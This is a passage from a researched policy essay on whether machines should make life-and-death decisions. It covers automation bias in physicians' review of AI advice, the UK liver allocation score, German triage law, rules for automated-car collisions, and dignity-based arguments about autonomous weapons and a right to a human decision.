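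Journalists have published detailed evidence of extremely fast reviews at one insurer and of pressure to conform at another, but nobody has established in court that either company's review was a sham. California's SB 1120 requires a doctor to consider the patient's own history, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. But a regulator would need records of review times to notice a violation, and in these two disputes such internal records became public only through leaks and litigation.

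### What improves oversight

Physicians who used CORA recorded their own judgement before they saw its answer. This is a commonly proposed safeguard for human reviewers, and Green considered it promising, but it did not protect the physicians well. In 48 cases, a physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, and in 17 of them the physician switched to the wrong answer. Physicians switched in 15 of the 23 cases where CORA cited a source that seemed to support its mistake, compared with 2 of the 25 where they saw no supporting source.

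Whether AI gave the first opinion or the second also made no decisive difference in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) describes. In either order, physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, but they did not clearly outperform AI alone. Having doctors decide before they see the AI's opinion is still worthwhile, because it lets a hospital track how often they change their minds and whether they were right to.

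In one study, physicians did better when they were warned about particular AI outputs. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The improvement came partly from the other models' ratings, and the method would fail if all of those models missed the same errors.

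Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people use AI. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's reasons, while the 2026 one found that people gained more from AI when they had explanations. The CORA experiment suggests both could be true because a persuasive source makes people more likely to accept both good and bad advice.

Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising than having a person recheck everything. In the 2026 meta-analysis, combinations did better when each handled different parts of a task, although this was a correlation across experiments and may have other causes. MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of almost 106,000 women, tested a form of selective referral. Software sent most mammograms to one radiologist instead of the usual two and reserved double reading for those with the highest risk. The radiologists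 found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual procedure, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. They also saw the software's marks on suspicious areas, so referral does not explain the whole gain. A radiologist still looked at every woman's images, so the software aided human decisions without taking them over.

Audits have the least evidence behind them, because no trial covered here measured how much they reduce errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends checking a sample of the cases in which reviewers agreed with the machine, to detect rubber-stamping, and requiring reviewers to give reasons whether they agree or disagree. Checking agreements is sensible because an audit of overrides alone would miss every mistake that reviewers let through. By sampling both agreements and overrides, a hospital could estimate *c* and *s* in the formula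 and find out whether its reviewers help.

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, a public agency should have to justify in writing why it suits the decision, show by experiment that any planned human oversight works, and win public approval. Green would ban some uses outright, however good the oversight. But for decisions that need little discretion, Green would let a trustworthy algorithm decide mostly or entirely by itself, because too much human involvement could make the results worse.

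### Rare fatal errors

Laboratory studies can measure how people handle common mistakes, but the errors that matter most for a red line may be rare. If researchers observe *n* independent decisions and see no fatal error, they can rule out only fatal error rates above roughly 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. For a trial with 736 decisions, as in the CORA experiment, that limit is about one in 245. A hospital that makes tens of thousands of triage decisions a year would need to rule out much lower rates.

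Measuring how many rare errors a reviewer would catch is even harder. If a program makes a fatal error once in 10,000 decisions, researchers would have to follow about 300,000 decisions to see 30 such errors. Even then, their estimate of the share that reviewers caught would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

Experimenters avoid this problem by making errors common. The AI was wrong in 30 per cent of cases in the main test of the 2023 mammography experiment and in 47 per cent of cases in the British experiment. Similarly, half of the cases in the Swedish study *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) were cancers, whereas a typical North American screening population has about four per thousand. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers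 miss a larger share of cancers as the disease becomes rarer. If the same is true of AI errors, laboratory studies overstate how many reviewers would catch in practice. But the studies could also understate this number, because volunteers know that no patient will suffer and often cannot ask a colleague or order another test.

Airports have a partial solution to the same problem. Security software inserts images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags, so that screeners see threats often enough to stay alert and supervisors can measure what they miss. Hospitals could similarly plant faulty outputs among real ones, as long as a second check stopped them before they affected a patient. But people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and nobody would have known to include the asthma pattern in the pneumonia program before researchers found it.

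## What it is to delegate a life-and-death decision

A life-and-death decision is a choice among options that differ in who is likely to die. A doctor who signs whatever a program suggests may have delegated such a decision without anyone saying so, because the program's output settled the case and no person decided it.

Suppose an ambulance service has one free ambulance and two callers with chest pain. Its software could have any of four roles:

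- **It informs.** The software estimates each caller's risk of dying, and a dispatcher decides where the ambulance goes.
- **It recommends.** The software proposes one of the callers and waits for the dispatcher to approve.
- **It decides unless overruled.** The software sends the ambulance at once, but the dispatcher can redirect it.
- **It decides alone.** The software sends the ambulance, and nobody can redirect it in time.

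Letting software decide alone is always delegation. If the software's choice takes effect unless the dispatcher overrules it, whether she has delegated the decision depends on what she does. She still decides if she looks at both calls and lets the choice stand, but not if she is watching fifty ambulances and never notices this one. She can also delegate the decision by approving a recommendation unread, much as the CJEU treated a credit score as the decision when lenders drew strongly on it. A person can reasonably be said to have decided if they considered the case, had the time and information to disagree, and could have changed the outcome.

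### Choosing a rule and deciding a case

The managers of the ambulance service also make a decision, long before anyone calls. They might instruct the software always to choose the caller with the higher risk of death. If writing that rule counts as deciding every case under it, machines never decide anything, because people wrote or trained all of them, and a ban on delegation would prohibit nothing. But if writing a rule never counts as deciding, the ban would forbid even a computerised queue. For example, *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* describes how the most urgent patients on Britain's liver transplant list come first, in order of waiting time, and a clerk could sort them by date just as a computer does.

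How much of a decision people delegate to a computer depends on how much their rule settles. People who write a waiting-time rule can tell from a description of two patients which one will come first, so they have in effect made the choice and the computer only sorts the patients. If people instead give a program a goal, such as saving as many years of life as possible, and let it work out from old records how much each symptom counts, they cannot predict who will come first without running the program. They have chosen the goal, but the program and its data determine who benefits.

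Writing a rule, even a fully predictable one, is different from deciding a patient's case. The people who write it never see the patient and cannot make an exception for a fact they did not think of. Such a rule would therefore not satisfy anyone who believes that each patient is owed a human decision.

### Defibrillators and emergency brakes

Taken literally, the slogan that machines must never make life-and-death decisions would forbid implantable defibrillators and automatic emergency braking, which the EU has required in all new cars since July 2024. Cameras or radar detect an imminent collision, and the car brakes if the driver does not. Drivers can often override the system by steering or accelerating, but they rarely have time, so in practice the system makes the decision without them.

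A defibrillator can miss a deadly heart rhythm, and a car that automatically brakes for a shadow can cause a fatal crash behind it. Yet hardly anyone wants to ban defibrillators or automatic braking. Four features could explain why.

One is that each device has a narrow task. A narrow task makes a device easier to test, but landmines and programs that rank patients for the last hospital bed also have narrow tasks.

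Consent explains more, but it cannot be essential, because people accept some automatic devices without it. Patients agree to have a defibrillator implanted and can ask a doctor to switch it off. But some public defibrillators are fully automatic and will shock an unconscious stranger without anyone pressing a button, and pedestrians have not consented to the automatic brakes of approaching cars.

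These examples still share a benefit to the person affected, because the stranger and the pedestrian both stand to gain. That benefit is missing when a police robot fires on someone or an insurer's software denies a claim. But benefit does not justify everything. In the *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving Report* (2017), a commission appointed by Germany's transport minister objected to care robots that would force patients to take their medicine, supposedly for their own good, arguing that people must remain free to refuse.

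The fourth feature is that the device does not choose between people. A defibrillator treats one patient, and saving him does not cause anyone else's death. Emergency braking is a less clear case, since stopping for a child can endanger the driver behind, but the system does not weigh one against the other. The German commission compared such systems to airbags. When an airbag inflates wrongly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected to reduce the risk.

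Speed matters because nobody could approve a shock or an emergency stop in time, so a ban would remove the device without putting a human decision in its place. But a robot gun can also be faster than a person, so speed alone cannot justify delegation. The best explanation of why people accept these devices is that they act for the benefit of the person affected, do not override a refusal, and do not choose between people. Organ allocation differs because it does choose between people.

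### The UK's liver score

On 31 March 2025 there were 781 patients on the UK liver transplant list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs it. Since March 2018 a computer has ranked most of the adults waiting for a liver from a donor who was declared brain-dead. It uses the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS), which it calculates for each patient whenever a liver becomes available:

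TBS = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

Both terms count only the next five years. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* notes that the score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

People chose the goal. A working group set up in 2013 compared several ways of offering livers and recommended this one a year later, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). An advisory group advises on the method, and the organisation's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* gives each transplant unit one vote in that group.

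For each liver, the computer selects a patient, whose transplant centre has 45 minutes to respond. The surgeon may decline the liver but may not give it to a different patient. The score therefore decides unless doctors overrule it, and they judge only whether the liver suits that patient. No person compares the patients with each other. Centres do turn livers down, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports between one and 18 offers to named patients per donor, with a median of two.

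When a liver comes from a donor whose heart has stopped, the computer instead offers it to a transplant centre, and the doctors there choose the patient. Britain has run both arrangements side by side for years.

#### Why younger patients wait longer

Suppose the program expects a 65-year-old to survive 1,600 of the next 1,825 days with a certain liver and 300 without a transplant, which gives a score of 1,300. It expects a 30-year-old to survive 1,600 days with the liver and 900 without, which gives a score of 700, so the 65-year-old gets the offer. But suppose the transplant would really let the older patient live for 12 years and the younger one for 35. The older patient would gain about 11 years and the younger one more than 32. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it counts only the first five years.

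In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues attribute the five-year limit to convenience, since five years of data were readily available and longer follow-up was not. They also point out that expected survival with a transplant is about four and a half years for most groups of patients. The score therefore mainly measures how soon someone will die without a transplant, although its designers wanted it to measure benefit as well.

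A liver specialist and NHS Blood and Transplant disagree about how badly this affects younger patients. The specialist told the Financial Times in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 by other routes. The specialist's claim was therefore too strong, but younger patients are still at a disadvantage. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites NHS figures, reported by the BBC, showing that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60.

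Putting the older patient first may save both patients in the example, because the 30-year-old can expect to live long enough to receive a later offer, while the 65-year-old probably cannot. But waiting also harms patients. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, three people who had transplants at 39, 41 and 46 describe becoming too ill to work. Another, who had a transplant at 27, had made a plan for suicide while waiting.

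#### Did the computer decide?

The disadvantage for younger patients was largely a human choice. Officials chose the five-year limit, and a patient group warned them in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the limit would underestimate what younger people gain.

The program also had a fault that nobody had intended. It predicted that patients with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than otherwise identical patients without cancer, so the score rarely selected them for a liver in the scheme's first three years. The fault was hard to see in the formulas because each group had its own. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the calculations in October 2022. In September 2019, a computer update for kidneys and pancreases had also changed the liver matching by accident, and the change lasted eight days.

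These faults do not show that doctors would choose better. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than the one it replaced, although they suspect the move from regional to national lists explains part of the gain. NHS Blood and Transplant's review gives less clear evidence of a gain. In the years before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the figure has varied between 6 and 12 per cent, and the pandemic makes these years hard to compare.

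The doctors' freedom to choose has helped some patients whom the score disadvantages. The charity PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose before the age of 40. In *NLOS*, the charity calls the livers that centres allocate themselves a lifeline for some of its members. According to the charity, an official review of the scheme recommended a simpler score based on need, an end to using age without adjustment, and a way for patients to appeal. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and would move to implementation.

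None of these reforms would end delegation. NHS Blood and Transplant could end it by using the score to draw up a shortlist and having doctors choose from it. Doctors could then consider facts that the score leaves out, but they could also treat similar patients differently, which a national scheme is supposed to prevent.

### The last intensive-care bed

Intensive-care triage is the choice of whom to treat when there are more patients than beds or ventilators. The doctors who make this choice can usually examine the patients, unlike the computer that ranks patients for liver transplants.

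Germany passed a law on such choices in December 2022. A year earlier, after a complaint by people with severe disabilities, its Constitutional Court had told legislators to protect disabled people when treatment runs short. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) summarises the law, which applied to shortages caused at least partly by an infectious disease:

- Doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival, and not age, disability or frailty as such.
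- In general, two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree.
- Once a patient had a bed or a ventilator, doctors could not take it away to give it to someone else.

The law did not mention AI, but the two-doctor rule would have stopped a hospital from letting software choose. Software could still have estimated each patient's chance of survival. The rule also set a minimum standard for the human decision.

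German legislators and the designers of the British liver score both had to choose how far ahead to look. That number can look technical, but it can determine which patient comes first, whether or not anyone treats it as a moral choice. The Germans considered only short-term survival so that disabled or elderly patients would not lose a bed for having fewer years to live. The British score counted survival only up to five years, which similarly left out the extra decades a young patient might gain, but its designers chose that limit because of the data they had.

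In November 2025 the Constitutional Court declared the law void, holding that it restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession and that the federal parliament had no power to pass it. The states may still legislate. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state commissioners for disabled people urged the states to agree on uniform protections against discrimination, and stressed that the court had not ruled on the law's content. *Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in the regional medical journal Hessisches Ärzteblatt, welcomed the ruling and argued that no law can ever regulate triage, because each case must be weighed carefully on its own.

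This dispute is about rules, and it would be much the same without computers. The editorial's argument counts against a strict formula even when a doctor applies it. The commissioners' position rests on the worry that doctors who are free to weigh each case may undervalue disabled lives without noticing. A program could apply a ban on considering disability more consistently than a tired doctor, but removing disability from its inputs would not be enough to make it fair. Narayanan and colleagues explain that what a program predicts often matters more for fairness than which facts it uses. A program that predicted survival over ten years could put many disabled patients last even if disability was not among its inputs.

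Triage decisions also differ in whether anyone can correct them. If a program refuses a patient a bed, the patient may still get one that becomes free in time, but a patient whose ventilator is reassigned will probably die within minutes or hours. A hospital that wanted to automate part of triage would therefore have less reason to automate the withdrawal of ventilators than admission.

### Unavoidable collisions

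The German ethics commission had fourteen members, among them philosophers, lawyers, engineers and a bishop, and a former judge of the Constitutional Court chaired it. Its 2017 report contains twenty rules for automated driving, most of them about ordinary safety. Rules 7 to 9 deal with accidents that a car can no longer avoid:

- The car must put human life before animals and property.
- Nobody can write a program that settles a choice between one human life and another in an ethically unquestionable way.
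- The car must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition, and must not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who take part in creating the risk, such as a car's passengers, must not sacrifice people who do not.

In the report's example, a car on a mountain road comes upon several children playing. A human driver could steer over the cliff and die, or risk killing the children. In an automated car, the programmer or a self-learning system has to make this choice beforehand and in general terms. Even if the choice is correct, the commission argues, the passenger's life or death then depends on someone else's decision. A driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court may excuse her afterwards because of the circumstances, and such an excuse can't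 be turned into an instruction for future accidents.

A driver who has half a second before a crash reacts by reflex and seldom makes a moral judgement, so the commission's contrast between a responsible driver and a program overstates how much judgement drivers exercise. Requiring a human decision at that moment would therefore mean either banning automated cars or accepting a decision made in advance.

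The rules also seem to contradict each other, since a car can hardly reduce the number of injuries without counting victims. The commission's answer is that the programmer makes the choice before any accident, when nobody knows who the victims will be. If a setting lowers the risk equally for every road user, it is in everyone's interest, including that of the person it eventually harms. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk but harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand. It still refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several others. Its members could not agree on what a car should do when everyone involved is already in danger and the car can only limit the number of deaths.

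The argument from equal risk works for a setting such as braking earlier, but it is weaker when a setting moves risk from one group to another. A car that keeps further away from lorries may have to drive closer to cyclists. Nobody is likely to die because of this on any single trip, so choosing the setting doesn't count as a life-and-death decision. Over millions of trips, however, it could have a larger effect on who dies than all the dramatic dilemmas combined. A ban on delegating life-and-death decisions would not cover this choice, which is better suited to safety regulation.

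The commission's rule on personal features differs from a ban on delegation because it limits the reasons a machine may act on, whoever wrote them into the program. The rule may also conflict with public opinion. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) collected about 40 million answers to such dilemmas online and found that people tended to spare the young over the old. If the rule applied to medicine, it would forbid the British liver score in its present form, because the score uses age. But age can help predict whether a treatment will work, whereas a pedestrian's age has no bearing on his right not to be run over.

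### One broad ban or three narrower ones

A broad ban would forbid any machine to settle a life-and-death decision unless a person decides the particular case. Legislators could instead choose one or more narrower bans:

- **A force ban:** no machine may decide to use potentially lethal force against a person.
- **A refusal ban:** no machine may decide to refuse or withdraw life-saving care.
- **A selection ban:** no machine may choose whom to save when it cannot save everyone.

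The broad ban would need an exemption for devices that act for the benefit of the person affected and do not choose between people. With that exemption, it would cover much the same cases as the three narrower bans together. The main difference would be in uses that nobody has thought of yet, which the broad ban would forbid until legislators exempted them and the narrower bans would permit until legislators banned them.

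Organisations could sometimes comply by changing very little. A carmaker could avoid the selection ban by programming its cars to always brake in their lane, without comparing possible victims. NHS Blood and Transplant might argue that surgeons already decide, because they can decline a liver. In the table, this does not count as deciding, because no surgeon chooses between the patients. The table is also based on the assumption that people who only wrote a rule have not decided the cases under it.

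| Case | Who decides | Choice between persons? | Did the person affected consent? | Can the result be reversed? | Bans that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted defibrillator | The device | No | Yes, to the implant | Not if it misses a deadly rhythm | Broad, unless exempted |
| Fully automatic public defibrillator | The device | No | No | Not if it misses a deadly rhythm | Broad, unless exempted |
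| Automatic emergency braking | The car, unless the driver overrides it | No | Pedestrians did not | No | Broad, unless exempted |
| Liver offered by score | The score; a surgeon can only decline | Yes | To joining the list, not to the ranking | Only before the transplant | Broad, selection |
| Liver allocated by a transplant centre | Doctors | Yes | To joining the list | Only before the transplant | None |
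| Last bed, assigned by a program | The program | Yes | No | Only if another bed becomes free in time | Broad, refusal, selection |
| Last bed, under Germany's former law | Two doctors | Yes | No | Only if another bed becomes free in time | None |
| Automated car that chooses whom to hit | The car, by a rule set in advance | Yes | No | No | Broad, selection |
| Insurer's software that denies life-saving care | The software | No | No | Only if an appeal succeeds in time | Broad, refusal |
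| Police robot that fires by itself | The robot | No, it targets one person | No | No | Broad, force |

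## The argument from dignity and moral judgement

Some people who oppose letting software make life-and-death decisions would still object if it made them better than any doctor or police officer. They believe that a person facing death is owed moral judgement, and that no machine can exercise it.

Most of their arguments come from the debate on autonomous weapons. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argued that a human must judge the killing legitimate "in each and every case" before anyone lets an automated process start lethal force. He distinguished whether a machine could make such decisions acceptably from whether it ought to make them at all. Christof Heyns, a lawyer who had investigated unlawful killings for the UN, drew the same distinction. Heyns (2017) thought that machines might one day choose targets as well as human soldiers do, but that this would not settle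 whether they should choose them. In his view, an attacker who leaves the choice to a machine treats the target as an object to destroy, and the target cannot appeal to anyone's humanity.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, takes a similar position. Its *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* warns that delegating such decisions diminishes the dignity of the people under attack and the moral agency of those who use the weapons. On 3 December 2026 the ICRC's blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, which calls for an urgent ban on autonomous weapons directed at people.

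### The premises

The dignity argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever decides that a person will die must recognise them as a person, meaning someone whose life matters and who has a claim to a justification.
2. A machine cannot recognise anyone in this sense.
3. When a machine's output settles the case, nobody else gives that recognition either.
4. Therefore, people may not leave the decision to a machine, however accurate it is.

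Supporters rarely state the third premise, but they need it. Without it, the people who built or deployed the machine might already have given all the recognition that dignity requires.

#### Is recognition necessary?

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, traces the first premise to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that even in war, people must treat their enemies as subjects and not as obstacles. But gunners who shell a map reference know nothing about the people there, and someone who lays a mine cannot know who will step on it. If those deaths lack recognition too, much of ordinary warfare is wrong by the same argument, not only the use of machines that choose targets. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, observes that supporters of a ban have struggled to agree on a property that always violates dignity and that belongs to all autonomous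 weapons and no others. Leveringhaus (2022) also finds that some of the ethical arguments do not distinguish autonomous weapons from established ones, and objects instead to the unpredictability of autonomous weapons.

A supporter can accept this result and also condemn mines and blind shelling. That position is consistent, but it turns the argument into a criticism of impersonal killing, whether or not a computer is involved.

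Lotteries are a harder case. After the American ship *William Brown* sank in 1841, sailors threw passengers out of an overloaded lifeboat. At one sailor's trial, the judge told the jury that the sailors should have chosen the victims by drawing lots. Drawing lots involves no judgement about who anyone is, yet many people consider it the most respectful method because it gives everyone the same chance. A supporter of the argument could reply that a program that ranks patients compares them, which a lottery does not. But then the objection is to the ranking, and it applies equally to a doctor who ranks patients with a scoresheet.

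Close personal attention can even be an insult. In the early 1960s, a Seattle hospital had far fewer places for kidney dialysis than patients who would die without it. A committee of mostly laypeople chose among the patients, considering factors such as income, marital status and church attendance. Its members looked at each candidate as a person, and critics were appalled that the committee had judged who was worth saving.

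The word "dignity" adds another difficulty. Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, calls it an open concept that lets fierce adversaries "speak with one voice". He would limit it to a core of individual rights, such as the right not to be severely humiliated and the right to help in severe need. He argues that autonomous weapons can violate these rights by terrorising civilians, but that other weapons can too, and he does not accept that a machine's choice is demeaning in itself. Koch (2024), in *Human dignity and autonomous robotics*, asks whether precise weapons that kill at once might offend dignity less than crude ones that leave people to die slowly. In medicine, Birnbacher's right to help could support using a machine if it rescued patients whom doctors would have missed.

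Dignity can also forbid a decision no matter who makes it. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. Although a human minister would have considered each case carefully, the judges held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as objects in order to save people on the ground.

These examples count against the first premise as a general rule. They are consistent with a narrower version, in which someone who deliberately uses force against a particular person must first consider that person's situation.

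#### Can a machine give it?

One of the two defences of the second premise is that machines lack the necessary abilities, and AI progress has weakened it. Asaro wrote that no known algorithm could weigh contradictory legal perspectives and draw insight from them. Sparrow thought that no machine without human-level general intelligence could make the contextual judgements war requires. Today's language models routinely set out rival interpretations of a rule and argue for each. They still make mistakes, but it is no longer safe to base a permanent ban on claims about what machines cannot do.

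The other defence is that recognition requires understanding, which no performance can prove. A model can write a moving paragraph about the value of a life without grasping what anybody would lose. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, recommend that campaigners put dignity first because engineers cannot answer it with a technical fix, which is true of this second defence. Its weakness is that it depends on an unresolved question about machine minds, and Sparrow himself makes an exception for a machine that had become a real moral agent. It is plausible, though, that present systems lack understanding, and few critics of the argument spend much effort denying it.

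#### Does someone else give it?

The two sides disagree most about the third premise. Sparrow considers that a robot may be only a tool, in which case the relevant relationship is between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. Like that officer, one who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away does not know who will die. If the officer who fires the missile can still respect the enemy, the officer who launches the robot apparently can too. Sparrow is uneasy with this because the more a machine chooses for itself, the less it seems to carry out anyone's intention. But he concedes that some planned weapons will have no agency and will only transmit their commanders' intentions.

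Sparrow therefore bases his objection instead on what using such a weapon expresses. Mutilating a dead soldier causes the soldier no pain, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for his humanity. Sparrow argues that sending a robot to kill people likewise "treat[s] them like vermin". What counts as contempt depends partly on shared convention, and he cites public hostility to killer robots as evidence of that convention. He admits that this makes the case "(much) weaker" than critics of the weapons would like, but thinks it is still strong enough to support a treaty.

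Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the difference between these weapons and accepted ones is illusory. They suggest that a commander who chooses the weapon that kills fewer civilians may be showing respect. In *Crimes of dispassion* (2023), Renic and Schwarz answer such defences by arguing that automated violence dehumanises its users as well as its targets, because authorisation and routine wear down moral restraint. If this prediction about human behaviour is right, it would be a reason for a ban even if the third premise were false.

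In civilian life, the third premise is weakest for simple rules such as a waiting list, because the officials who wrote the rule can justify its result to the patient who comes second. They can give that patient much less justification if a program worked out the ranking from old records.

### Acting for moral reasons

A separate argument concerns the reasons behind an act rather than the recognition of its victim. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make two claims in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). The first is that moral judgement cannot be reduced to a list of rules, so no robot can replicate it. The second is meant to hold even if the first is false: a machine might make the same choices as a good person, or better ones, but it could not make them for the right reasons, because it does not act for moral reasons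 at all.

One argument against autonomous weapons compares the machine to a sociopathic soldier who follows every rule of war but never sees harm to someone as a reason not to act. Many people would feel that an army should not send him to kill, even if he behaves perfectly. If so, the same objection should apply to an equally indifferent machine.

Part of that feeling probably comes from fear of what the soldier might do next. Testing the argument means imagining that his good behaviour is certain, which makes the objection harder to sustain. He also fails to care as people should, whereas a machine that lacks moral reasons isn't failing at anything. Nobody thinks a landslide that kills a village has acted wrongly, though it has no moral reasons either.

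So if there is a wrong, the people who deploy the machine must commit it. They do have reasons, which can be good or bad. A police chief might buy an armed robot because he does not want any officer to have to think about whom it kills. A hospital might buy a triage program because it expects more patients to survive. The machine lacks moral reasons in both cases, so that lack cannot explain why the police chief's conduct seems so much worse. The argument condemns the police chief only if people who take a life have a duty to weigh that life themselves, which is close to the first premise of the dignity argument.

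Motives also matter less in rescue. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that someone who saves a drowning person does what is right, whether out of duty or in the hope of payment. A defibrillator has no motive, but that does not leave the patient whose heart it restarts any worse off.

Purves and his co-authors conclude only that a machine's decision is morally deficient in at least one respect. A large enough benefit could outweigh that defect. The argument therefore gives a reason to prefer human decisions, but it does not justify an absolute ban on machine decisions.

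### From killing to rescue

When the dignity argument moves from war to civilian life, it gets stronger in policing and weaker in most of medicine.

Asaro applied his principle to policing, border control and the guarding of prisoners. The artillery objection is weak there, because police may not shell an area. Heyns explains that commanders in war may attack people because they belong to the enemy's forces. Under human rights law, however, police may use deadly force only against a specific individual who poses an immediate lethal threat. Human rights law therefore already requires a judgement about that individual, which fits the narrower version of the first premise. The dignity argument thus supports a ban on machines that decide to use lethal force more strongly in policing than in war.

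Heyns went further, calling any use of unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity" (quoted in ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems*, 2018). This would include the remote-controlled robot in Dallas, although people made every decision in that case. His objection is partly to killing at a distance, which a ban on delegating decisions to machines would not prevent.

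An insurer whose software refuses a patient life-saving care decides against a particular person, usually for the benefit of others, even though it does not aim at the patient's death. The patient can reasonably demand that someone answer for the refusal. Asaro lists the denial of health care among the automated decisions to which similar arguments might apply. The patient has a claim to a justification, as a person targeted in war does, but it is less clear that the justification must come before the decision.

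Nobody is a target in triage. When two patients have a claim to the same bed, whoever gives it to one does not intend the other to die. Recognition may even distort the choice, because a doctor can feel more for the patient she has met. In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995), Daniel Batson and colleagues told students about a terminally ill girl on a waiting list and let them move her ahead of children who were needier or had waited longer. About a third of those told to stay objective moved her up, compared with about three-quarters of those told to imagine her feelings. A person can recognise one patient and still wrong the others, so the first premise gives little support to a ban on letting machines select whom to save.

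Rescue devices are the clearest case where the argument does not apply, because a device such as an implanted defibrillator does not decide that anyone will die.

#### A patient who wants the machine

Some people might prefer a machine's decision. A patient might trust a program more than a tired doctor, or fear that a doctor will undervalue her life because she is disabled. Refusing her the program to protect her dignity would override her own judgement, which dignity is supposed to protect.

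Civilians in war may prefer attacks by robots to attacks by frightened young soldiers, but Sparrow regards this consent as coerced because the attacker created the danger. His argument usually fails for hospitals, which did not cause their patients' illnesses. It has some force if a government cuts the number of doctors and then asks patients to choose between a program now and a doctor in six hours.

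Consent has a different limit in triage, where two patients may need the same bed. If one wants the program to decide who gets it and the other wants a doctor to decide, the first patient's choice cannot bind the second. Both would have to agree on the method before either knew who would benefit, which in practice requires a public decision about the rules.

#### The Vatican's position

The Holy See, the governing body of the Catholic Church, published *Antiqua et Nova* in January 2025. The document, written by two Vatican departments, states that only a human being is truly a moral agent and repeats Pope Francis's demand that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. It also applies the idea to medicine, stating that decisions about a patient's treatment "should never be delegated to AI". It rejects using AI to decide who gets treatment mainly on economic or efficiency grounds,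 and warns of a "medicine for the rich".

Unlike most texts from the weapons debate, this one covers civilian care directly. But its two main reasons for the medical rule are the doctor's responsibility and the relationship between doctor and patient, which apply better to a patient whom a doctor treats for months than to one of fifty callers waiting for an ambulance. It also bases human dignity on the belief that God created people in his image. A treaty among 193 states cannot depend on that belief, although people can reach the same rule from other premises.

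Pope Leo XIV has since called for people to "disarm" AI. Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit, defends that call in *The machines must not choose who dies* and warns that the people least able to develop automated weapons or defend themselves against them will suffer most from their use. Health care could follow a similar pattern if wealthy patients keep their doctors while public clinics rely on software. That would be unjust even if the software were good, because only some people would have a choice. Equal access to human care would address this injustice more directly than a ban on delegation.

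### A right to a human decision

The dignity argument can also be made as a legal claim that each person has a right to have a human decide their case. Asaro derives this right from due process, the principle that a state must follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's life, liberty or property. He understands due process as a right to question the rules, and how they apply to one's own case, in front of someone capable of human understanding. In his view, no machine, however well it performs, would be an acceptable substitute for a human when the state decides about a person's human rights.

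Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined the idea in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and doubted that it has a general justification. He considered four possible grounds:

- **Accuracy.** Machines are sometimes more accurate than people, so this ground can favour either.
- **Participation and reasons.** People want to be heard and to get an explanation, but many human decisions offer neither.
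- **Individual treatment.** Software judges people by their resemblance to others, but officials generalise too.
- **Effects on others.** Machine decisions can harm third parties or society, but this does not give every individual a right to a human decision.

Huq instead proposed a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", with safeguards for privacy and against discrimination. The insurance disputes illustrate his second point. If a Cigna doctor really did reject claims in 1.2 seconds each, the patients gained nothing from having a human make the decision.

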